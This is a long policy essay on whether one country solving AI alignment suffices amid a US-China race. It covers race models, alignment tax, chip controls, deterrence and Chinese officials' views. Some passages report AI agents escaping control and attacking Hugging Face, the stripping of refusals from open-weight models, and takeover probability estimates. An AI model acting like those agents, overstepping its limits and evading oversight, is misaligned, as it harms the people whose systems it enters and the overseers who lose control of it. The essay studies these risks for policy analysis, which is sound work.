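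Open-weight models are the hardest case because a user can undo the alignment with further training, even if the developer applied the method perfectly. How easily a user can do this depends on how deep the alignment goes. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites studies that traced refusals in particular model families to small components inside the model, which are an obvious target for anyone who wants to disable the refusals. It cautions that this doesn't show that all safety is a filter added at the end. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) starts earlier, by adding artificial texts to the data a model first learns from. Alignment instilled this way may be harder to remove, although someone with enough hardware could still retrain the model.

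Stripping out refusals mainly makes a model easier to misuse, and a model without them won't necessarily pursue goals of its own. But it means that users may not keep a method their developer adopted, so thousands of people with a copy would have to use it, not just the five developers in the example. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, reports that Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many models. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and not every Chinese model is open-weight. Still, a method that only American companies used would leave out much of the AI that people use.

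### What alignment costs

Researchers use the terms "alignment tax" and "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a model safe. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines this tax as the model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. A model that solved 80 problems out of 100 before and 76 afterwards has a tax of four points.

Researchers disagree about whether the alignment tax, the ability a model loses when it is made safer, is avoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes one study in which training on human feedback weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. In another, the safer a reasoning model became, the more general ability it lost. The survey treats the loss as inevitable by definition and says that even the better remedies have a slight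 drawback. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

Several groups are trying to eliminate the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists some of their methods, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning during safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) teaches a model to reason about safety, then picks training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers whose quality can be verified. It claims better safety with no loss of general ability.

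This is modestly good news, but most of the work is about teaching models to refuse malicious requests. Nobody knows how large the tax would be for making a much more capable system keep to its limits while it works alone for weeks. Time may also matter more than test scores. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the tax as extra computation and delay, and argues that American and Chinese developers are rationally keeping it as low as they can. Its evidence is thin, though. It mentions that major laboratories have closed safety teams, but a company can close a team and move the work elsewhere.

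### The race model

How much a team can slow down for safety depends on the competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this that later papers on AI races still use as a starting point. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

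A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity, ranging from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. It stops cutting when the gain and the loss balance:

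se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leading team only needs to watch the second. Suppose the leader has safety level s and is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the second team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff from winning. Staying second is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team therefore holds back as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader can be completely safe without being overtaken only if Δ is at least as large as e. In an intermediate case, where each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are careful and weak ones take risks.

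The next table shows the chance of disaster calculated from these formulas with µ = 2, which means that capability varies over twice the range that safety does.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

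In the model, reducing enmity between teams never increases the danger, and the model's designers suggest doing so by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, weak teams take most of the risks, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak.

Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing, since a team that finds a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager, 2024) gives a more mixed picture. A state that overestimates its rival may neglect safety for no reason, and one that learns it is far behind may give up the race. In Trager's model, public knowledge is less dangerous than private knowledge unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. Armstrong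 and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead.

The model's assumption about how much safety slows a team matters even more for whether one country's solution would be enough. It assumes that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by a full unit. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, explains that this trade-off represents technical standards that slow a developer down. A good alignment method would reduce the loss. If a unit of safety lowers the score by only k units, the formula for teams that know nothing becomes s = µ/(ken). With five teams, full enmity and µ = 2, halving the loss reduces the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent. At two-fifths of the original loss, every team chooses complete safety without a treaty. So the method can still lower a team's score, but how small the loss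 must be depends on how many rivals there are and how much they dread each other's success, which nobody has measured for Washington and Beijing.

The model also ends when the first team wins, and only the winner's safety counts. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, observe that Chinese systems tend to match the best American ones some months later, and they expect several countries to have very powerful AI. If they are right, a safe winner protects the world only from its own system, and the next developer adds its own 2 per cent risk, as in the earlier example. Every team in the model also knows how to be completely safe, which no real developer does.

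People in a laboratory behave somewhat like these teams. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind leaned more towards the unsafe option. We can't predict from a simplified game what the Chinese or American government would do, but the result makes it harder to dismiss the case in which four rivals hurry and cancel out the gain from the fifth's success.

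### Would rivals adopt it in time?

A rival should find it easier to adopt a known alignment method than to stop racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing makes the opponent more likely to race and people may overestimate the prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can each race or pause, with the outcome depending on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm an uncontrolled system would cause, and technical uncertainty. A state can adopt an alignment method that takes few resources and keep racing, so it doesn't have to decide first whether racing is in its interest.

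Adopting an alignment method also benefits the adopter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition doesn't always reduce safety, because developers may be liable for damage and reliable systems are worth more. A Chinese company that wants to sell AI agents to banks has much the same reason as an American one to stop those agents from making up results. Barrett describes how a technology can spread without enforcement once so many countries have adopted it that the rest gain by joining. If banks, insurers and foreign regulators came to expect the method, holdouts would lose business.

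One country solving alignment isn't enough if the method is expensive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that a company can't credibly promise to keep up its safety standards unless someone outside enforces them, so each company has to worry that the others will quietly drop the costly parts. A method's convenience matters as well as its performance. The approach in *Alignment Pretraining* is easy to adopt because it adds data to a developer's existing training mix and needs no new algorithm or architecture.

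Even so, the alignment method has to reach the rival in time. If the method changes what a model learns at the start of training, the rival has to train and test a new model to use it, and Brundage and Werner put the gap between the two countries at only months. If the leader finds the method just before deploying, the rival may have already trained a comparable system without it, and may also be using that system internally, where outsiders can't see. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race shortens the time available for alignment and makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety research.

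The leading country may have some time before a laggard uses risky AI. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a weak or only moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. Stafford and Trager (2022) find in *The IAEA Solution* that a leader can sometimes gain more time by sharing other discoveries with a laggard that gives up the dangerous technology. Each side would keep this bargain out of self-interest, but when the reward for being first is high, the bargain holds only for certain sizes of gap between them.

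### Could aligned systems defend everyone else?

Some people think rivals don't need to adopt the method, provided that the aligned systems are strong enough to contain the others. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) takes a version of this view, arguing that the only way to guarantee that an aligned system wins the race is to win it oneself with such a system. It also acknowledges that the system's alignment would have to improve as fast as its intelligence, which is most of the original problem. By this argument, a lead would benefit everyone's safety as well as the leader's power.

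The third row of the five-developer table shows the effect of defence, which lowers the joint risk more than the first developer's own perfect safety does. But halving the risk from the other four developers still leaves a joint risk of 3.9 per cent. To bring it down to 1 per cent without anyone else adopting the method, the defenders would have to prevent seven out of every eight catastrophes that those developers would otherwise cause.

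Defenders could prevent some attacks. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm before the break-in at Hugging Face, which shows what a defender inside the same company might do. A defender outside the company has to cover every possible target, from the Pentagon to the statistics portal of an Australian health scheme. Brundage and Werner want the American government to patch flaws in open-source code on a large scale, which would protect Chinese users too. Only one country needs to write a patch, but every operator has to install it, so protection still depends on the weakest link. Barrett sees a similar problem with bioterrorism. Each country gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit of preventing an attack and can't rely on the others to prevent one, so countries spend too little on prevention and more on stockpiling vaccines for themselves.

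Defence also has to be quicker or cheaper than attack, unless the defending systems are considerably more capable than the attacking ones. Defence may have that advantage with software flaws, which a defender can find and repair before an attack. It's much less likely to have it against an engineered disease, because even a quickly designed vaccine still has to be given to billions of people.

Borders also make it harder for one country to stop another's dangerous AI. If a Chinese laboratory loses control of a model inside its own data centre, an American defender may see nothing until the model acts somewhere else. To stop it earlier, the defender would need permission to enter. Without it, Beijing would struggle to tell the intervention from an attack. A system that can shut down any dangerous AI in the world can also shut down other things, and a government that fears this has another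 reason to hurry with its own.

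## Would it be safer for the leading country to go first?

Some people who take the danger seriously still want the United States to solve alignment at home while staying ahead of China. A country with a lead can pause to test and repair an AI system before anyone overtakes it, which a country level with its rival can't do. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues shows a similar effect when the teams know one another's capabilities. Supporters of this approach also see a Chinese victory as a danger in itself, because whoever has the strongest AI may use it to dominate everyone else.

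### Alignment as a way to win

In *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a country would need alignment to win. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, feared that China could turn an early AGI into a decisive advantage. But he doubted that anyone would be allowed to deploy a system that experts gave a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity. He expected voters, company boards and security officials to step in, perhaps clumsily, as they did in early 2020, when America went from ignoring covid to locking down within weeks. A developer that could show its system was safe could go ahead while the others waited. He concluded that even someone who cared only about beating China should spend far more on alignment and look for a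 method so clear that experts agree it works.

Events in 2026 support part of this. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its own training, so misalignment delayed a leading developer. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls cut off all access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. Those two delays support Aschenbrenner less directly, because the officials were worried about the models' capabilities, which a well-aligned model can also have.

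His argument also assumes that public alarm slows every competitor. If one government accepts a risk that voters in the other country reject, only the second country will require alignment before deployment. Aschenbrenner asked in a footnote whether developers would keep alignment techniques secret once those techniques became a competitive advantage. The more companies accept the argument and invest in alignment as a way to win, the less reason they have to share the results.

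### Slowing down by as much as the lead allows

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants American companies to use some of their lead to work on safety. Companies could keep training models, but they would take the time they need to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, and studying alignment on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Two things changed his mind in 2026. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He worries that within 6 to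 12 months a similar group of agents, no worse aligned but more capable, could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His first step is for each frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so that they can check training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of that is legally difficult and would need government support. Last, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. He doesn't insist on that order. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) summarises the possible agreements with China as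 ranging from bans on particular dangerous uses to limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement. He considers a broad limit on the overall pace of development much harder to achieve.

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because beyond that point Chinese projects would overtake them. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he predicts that those projects would take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if they avoided disaster, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

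Four months earlier, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) made a more detailed case for a long lead. It describes two futures. In one, the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, the gaps remain and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic expects a close race to lead companies to release models sooner and test them less, and governments to avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind. It notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

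Its best example is Claude Mythos Preview. If a Chinese laboratory had first built a model equally good at finding software flaws, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws. Instead, defenders had it first, and Anthropic reports that the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. This lead of months improved safety against misuse, but the time went into repairing other people's software, and nobody used it to make the model itself easier to trust.

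Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policy, because rules that keep chips from Chinese developers or stop them from copying American models would weaken its competitors. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for independent evidence for the argument's two main assumptions, that a lead in AI gives a country power and that the leader will use its lead to make AI safer.

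Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he disputes the first assumption. A country can lead in benchmark scores but trail in robotics, factories or everyday use, and the gaps that matter militarily are specific ones, such as the ability to launch a cyberattack that the other side can't detect. He also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by describing AI as something that may escape human control when he discusses alignment, but as an obedient tool of the state that owns it when he discusses China. The two fears are compatible, since Amodei lists loss of control and domination as separate ways for a Chinese lead to go wrong. But they call for different remedies. If the greater danger is that nobody can control these systems, an American system would be dangerous too, and how carefully developers work matters more than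 who finishes first.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, before Amodei's essay, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei also signed. The letter had 1,224 signatures when the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced most of it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

The signatories say that the leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research, and that capabilities may then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They say society may need "the option to buy time", but every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately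 pacing automated AI development.

The signatories don't ask anyone to slow down now. The Decoder compares their request to asking for brakes, and notes that they disagree with each other. The letter leaves open who would decide to slow down and when, and that vagueness probably helped to collect signatures. But it goes further than the argument from a lead, because if no country can slow down alone, the United States needs an international mechanism even while it is ahead. Speaking after the Hugging Face attack, Altman gave another reason for pacing, which was to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels".

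### "Whoever wins AI wins"

President Trump also wants America to stay ahead. According to Kumari, he opposes calls to slow down because he thinks the United States can't risk losing its advantage, and has said that "whoever wins AI wins". Anthropic's paper predicts a continuing contest that neither side wins for good, and rejects the idea of a race with a finishing line.

There is a reasonable argument for Trump's view. If AI speeds up AI research, an early advantage may compound, so a month's delay now could set a country back more than a month's delay later. The loss from slowing down is also fairly certain, while experts disagree about the danger. But the same compounding makes mistakes worse. A company that uses a subtly misaligned model to build the next model may pass the fault on to it, and a faster cycle leaves less time to notice the fault.

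In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He instead proposes American legislation that would include independent testing, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a requirement to pace the frontier.

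Only the first of those reasons depends on China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz therefore asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If he would, a workable treaty is better than a lead, which is a substitute for it. If he wouldn't, he is relying on his belief that careful companies can build these systems safely, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this.

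### How long is the lead?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In early 2026 it estimated that, since 2023, Chinese models had taken an average of seven months to match the scores of earlier American ones, with individual gaps of between 4 and 14 months. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that the best open-weight models were roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The two figures are similar because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the British figure measures how soon anyone, including a criminal, can get capabilities that only a few companies had before.

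Later estimates of the American lead are vaguer but similar. In May 2026 Anthropic put it at several months or more. Fortune's reporting, which Kumari summarised in September, also put American companies months ahead. According to data Fortune cited from the measurement company Larridin, some Chinese models could handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks Larridin tracks at around a fifth of the cost. American models kept their advantage on the hardest tasks.

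All of these measurements depend on models that outsiders can test. If an American company keeps its strongest model in-house, the true gap is wider than the measured one. The measured gap also shrinks if officials delay an American release, even though neither country's abilities have changed. Matching a score is also easier than beating it. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, especially when judged by whether China would advance the frontier on its own.

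The lead in computing power is much larger. According to a White House report that Kumari cites, the United States has 74 per cent of the world's compute. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4 per cent as much processing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Yet American models are only months ahead. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese talent, smuggled and rented American chips, and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of someone else's. Chinese companies have also learned to use computing power more efficiently. These explanations matter because a government can act against smuggling but can do very little about talent.

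### What could months buy?

If American models are seven months ahead, and American companies halve their speed while Chinese companies keep theirs, China catches up after 14 months. In that time, the American companies make progress that would have taken seven months at full speed, so they gain seven months for safety work. This equals their original lead, and they would gain the same by stopping completely for seven months.

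The Americans would do better if Chinese progress depended on theirs. *America First* considers it very plausible that slowing American models would also slow open models elsewhere, drawing on the researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of what lay behind Moonshot's success. If Chinese companies slowed to three-quarters of their former speed, they would need 28 months to catch up, and the Americans would gain 14 months.

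| Initial lead | Chinese speed while America goes at half speed | Months until China draws level | Extra months for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Full | 14 | 7 |
| 7 months | Three-quarters | 28 | 14 |
| 18 months | Full | 36 | 18 |
| 18 months | Three-quarters | 72 | 36 |

Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability. With today's lead, the Americans would get that time only if slowing down also held China back. A lead of 12 to 24 months, as in Anthropic's better scenario, would give them the time even if China didn't slow down, but they don't have that lead yet. Kumari reports that Amodei expects chip controls and better security to widen the gap over the next three to five years. The botnet he fears could come within a year, so the most dangerous period may arrive before the Americans have the lead that is supposed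 to make it safe.

A country that slows down to work on safety also loses that much of its lead. If America uses all seven months of its lead, it has no margin left for deterring China or bargaining. Amodei says coordinated pacing would give companies time without sacrificing the American lead, but this is true only if something else slows China by about as much.

Some useful safety work can be done in a few months. A company could run its monitors on every test, repair its sandboxes, and let outsiders look for faults in its training. OpenAI's failures in July suggest that such basic measures are quite valuable. A company might also be able to make a strong safety case for one model in that time. But nobody knows whether a general alignment method is six months or twenty years away.

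Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) compares what safety researchers could do with different amounts of time. The plans differ in how much political will they need.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead for the work | 1 to 3 years |
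| C | The leading company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with a limited share of its compute | Little or none beyond the company's normal pace |

In Plan C, researchers would hurry towards a "handoff", the point at which AI systems take over the safety work, and would have to accept that the result might be "janky". Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems seize control at under a tenth in Plan A, about a fifth in Plan C and nearly a half in Plan D. These are one researcher's judgements and are not based on experiments. If he is roughly right, a national lead is much better than nothing and international cooperation is better still. The largest improvement would be from Plan D to Plan C, and it would come from a company deciding to use the time it already has.

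That decision is harder than the seven-month lead suggests, because American companies also compete with one another. A company seven months ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of another firm in California. Without Amodei's second step, or a law that binds all the companies, no company controls the national lead it is supposed to use.

Ordinary safety rules would reduce a country's lead far less than a slowdown would. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, has estimated that the rules under discussion in America would add only about 1 per cent to the cost of training a model. If American companies offset this by buying 1 per cent less compute, an elevenfold American advantage in compute would shrink to about 10.9-fold. This is a good answer to anyone who opposes testing and reporting requirements because of China, but it doesn't apply to pacing, which deliberately holds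 back progress and could delay it by months.

### Do chip controls buy time or cost trust?

The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The reasoning is that developers need compute to train models, serve customers, and run the experiments that lead to better methods. If AI systems do more of the research, compute will matter even more. China lacks the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and executives at its leading AI companies say a chip shortage holds them back.

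Chinese companies can get around American export controls on chips. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres, because the law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close that gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. Anthropic estimates that America's lead could grow to 12 months or more if smuggling, remote use and the distillation of American models were all stopped.

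Critics doubt the timetable. Anthropic's paper expects transformative AI by 2028, and ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* points out that in January 2025 Amodei had predicted it for 2026 or 2027. That slip of a year or so is small, and progress has since accelerated. But the timing matters because export controls used to gain time also encourage China to make its own chips, so they work best if the decisive period comes soon and is short.

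Trump's position on chips is less strict than his talk of winning suggests. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains that he was willing to sell China Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the best, though Beijing avoided buying it because it wanted to develop its own industry. Amodei, who wants to slow down, would withhold such chips. Up to September, Trump's administration had also held back from harsher action against smuggling and distillation, partly because China can restrict rare earths, the metals that missiles and drones need, and because American data centres contain many Chinese components.

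Washington tightened its export controls on 16 November 2026, less than two months after Xi's visit. In his November essay, Amodei asks the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and Anthropic argues in its paper that talks go best when America is far ahead. A rival that expects to lose a race has more reason to accept limits on it, and Washington could offer to ease the controls in return.

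The opposing argument is that China will see the controls as an attempt to keep it weak, and will then see every American proposal to slow down as part of the same attempt. Beijing has already voiced this suspicion. The September summit is some evidence against the strongest version of the argument, because the two governments agreed on an incident channel while controls were in force. But a channel for warnings requires very little trust. To agree to pace development, China would have to accept a limit while it is behind, and America would be asking for that limit while working to widen the gap. Chip controls may therefore help Plan B but hinder Plan A.

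### Would a rival let the leader finish?

China might try to stop America from extending its lead, whereas the argument for going first assumes that China would go on competing as before. Bauschard writes that China could see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its time to act was running out. He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

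Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang build a theory of deterrence on that possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Suppose one state is about to build superintelligence alone. It can dominate its rivals if it keeps control of the system, and everyone may die if it doesn't. Its rivals can't accept either outcome, so they will sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, going as far as strikes on data centres. Since each side knows the other would do this, neither tries to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

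"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a bid for a decisive lead in AI is dangerous even if the leader is careful, because a rival can't safely wait to find out whether it is. China would then have reason to object even to an American project that was perfectly aligned. The paper opposes trying to win outright, but not competition as such. It recommends that America make more of its own chips and keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

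For the threat to work, each side must know roughly how close the other is. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not whether the software inside has just improved, and Epoch and the British institute can measure only models they have access to. With recursive self-improvement, the time between an ordinary research project and a decisive one might be short. A state that can't tell how close its rival is may strike too early or fail to strike in time.

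Sabotage may also fail. A cyberattack might delay a training run by weeks, until the developer restores a copy and improves its security. A company can also protect its work by spreading it over many sites. Destroying the data centres would be more effective, but it would mean attacking the territory of a nuclear power. The threat may not deter leaders, because they may doubt that a rival would go that far over a computer program. The trigger is also less clear than in nuclear deterrence, because dangerous AI work can look like routine research, while the destruction of a city is unmistakable.

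The events of July add a problem that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could not have had in mind. If escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese AI laboratory as anonymously as they entered Hugging Face, Beijing could easily mistake the break-in for the first stage of sabotage and retaliate. For deterrence to work, each government would need at least a reliable way to tell the other that an attack was an accident, and the other would need some reason to believe it.

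## Does China see the same danger?

Whether Beijing would agree to anything depends partly on what Chinese officials fear, but Americans who argue about pacing mostly treat China as a competitor that will speed up or slow down in response to the United States. Kyle Chan, who writes about Chinese technology policy, thinks AI safety experts too often assume that China shares their worries. In an essay shortly before the September summit, he pointed out that China's leaders and AI founders don't talk the way Sam Altman did in 2015, when he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Two months later, one of the Communist Party's most authoritative journals published a warning close to Altman's.

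### What officials have said

President Xi Jinping warned of a "loss of control" of AI in June 2026, according to CBS News, or in July, according to Chan. In July he also spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, where he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses so that AI "always remains under human control". ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes the speech in English. Safety was one of its four themes, along with open innovation, exchange between civilisations and global governance.

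In September the government published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to a Bloomberg column republished by Mint, the framework describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether this could escape human control. This closely resembles the American worry about recursive self-improvement. A senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, later warned of "extreme loss of control" and cited the American break-ins.

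Chinese readers get these warnings too, which suggests that Beijing did not write them only for foreigners, even though the framework also came out in English. Three days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the website of Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, published a commentary by Zhong (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong compares the agents to a pupil who climbs out of an exam and searches the teacher's office for the answers. The commentary explains Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole planet into paper clips, and cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that humans lose control completely. Zhong adds that an agent may act unsafely even if everything it is told is safe, because it can combine hundreds of small operations into a route its designers never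 imagined.

Zhong argues that China should keep developing AI and govern it faster, and does not conclude that anyone should slow down. Zhong criticises Europe for regulating too strictly and the United States for leaving too much to the market, and treats the July attack as proof that the American approach is mistaken. A Chinese official can therefore take loss of control seriously and still see it mainly as an American failure.

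Chinese officials were expressing such concerns well before 2026. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects many of their statements. MIRI advocates an international agreement on superintelligence, and as the title suggests, the memo leaves out the discouraging signals, but the quotations are still useful. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". A year later, according to The Economist, a report from the Party's central committee listed AI risks beside biohazards and natural disasters and for the first time called for AI safety monitoring.

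Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang came closest to the American case for pacing at Davos in January 2025, when he warned that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He proposed negotiating rules under the United Nations so that AI would bring benefits rather than disaster. Premier Li Qiang also called for a global framework that summer, at the conference where China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The officials in MIRI's memo want rules, monitoring and international bodies, but none of them asks developers to slow down.

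### The Qiushi article

In mid-November 2026, Qiushi published an article about an "intelligence explosion". The article warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

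Readers disagree about whether it signals a change of policy or expresses only the journal's own opinion. The meaning of 智能爆发 is also uncertain, because some Chinese readers understand it more loosely as an "intelligence burst", which need not mean a process that escapes its makers' control. But the warning about human survival doesn't depend on how the term is translated.

Qiushi has also published articles with a very different emphasis. In May it carried *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026), on the AI frontier and the competition over it. Yu Xiaohui, who heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, relayed Xi's view that speeding up AI development is a strategic question for the country. A month later the Party journal Red Flag Manuscripts printed three scholars' views on what people need more of as AI gets stronger (红旗文稿, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, 2026). One of them, Yang Jianlei,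 describes AI as a tool with no consciousness or values of its own. He blames panic about machines replacing people on ignorance of the technology, and worries that it could lead to strategic misjudgements.

The November article is hard to reconcile with Yang's but compatible with Yu's, since neither calls for slowing down. It appeared a few days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, so it may have been timed for diplomatic reasons. The framework and Xi's speeches make it less likely that one editor was acting alone. Together they suggest that Party writers are now allowed to discuss human extinction as a serious possibility, but they give little sign that the leadership has decided what to do about it.

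The foreign ministry has been much less receptive. In September, after Amodei asked democracies to keep their AI lead as large as possible so that they could control the pace of development, the ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupt global AI governance. Leia Wang, a scholar at Carnegie, told CBS News that Beijing sees calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. Amodei had tied safety to keeping China behind, so Beijing had an obvious reason to reject his proposal. We don't know how it would respond to one that didn't require China to stay behind.

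State media kept up the criticism after the Qiushi article. On 23 November, the New York Times published an essay predicting that China would panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies, so Americans worried about AI would not have to choose between caution and keeping their lead. A Global Times editorial, *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI*, compared the essay to fiction and mocked the American debate over whether to "arbitrarily slow AI development". The editorial also repeated the official line that AI must be secure and controllable.

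### What the government has done

China's binding rules deal mostly with other dangers. Chan lists deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that contradict the Party line on Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, emotional dependence, harm to children, and a mass movement strong enough to topple the Party. Developers must register most new public models with the government and run a series of tests on them before release. They must also label AI-generated content and limit how humanlike their chatbots are.

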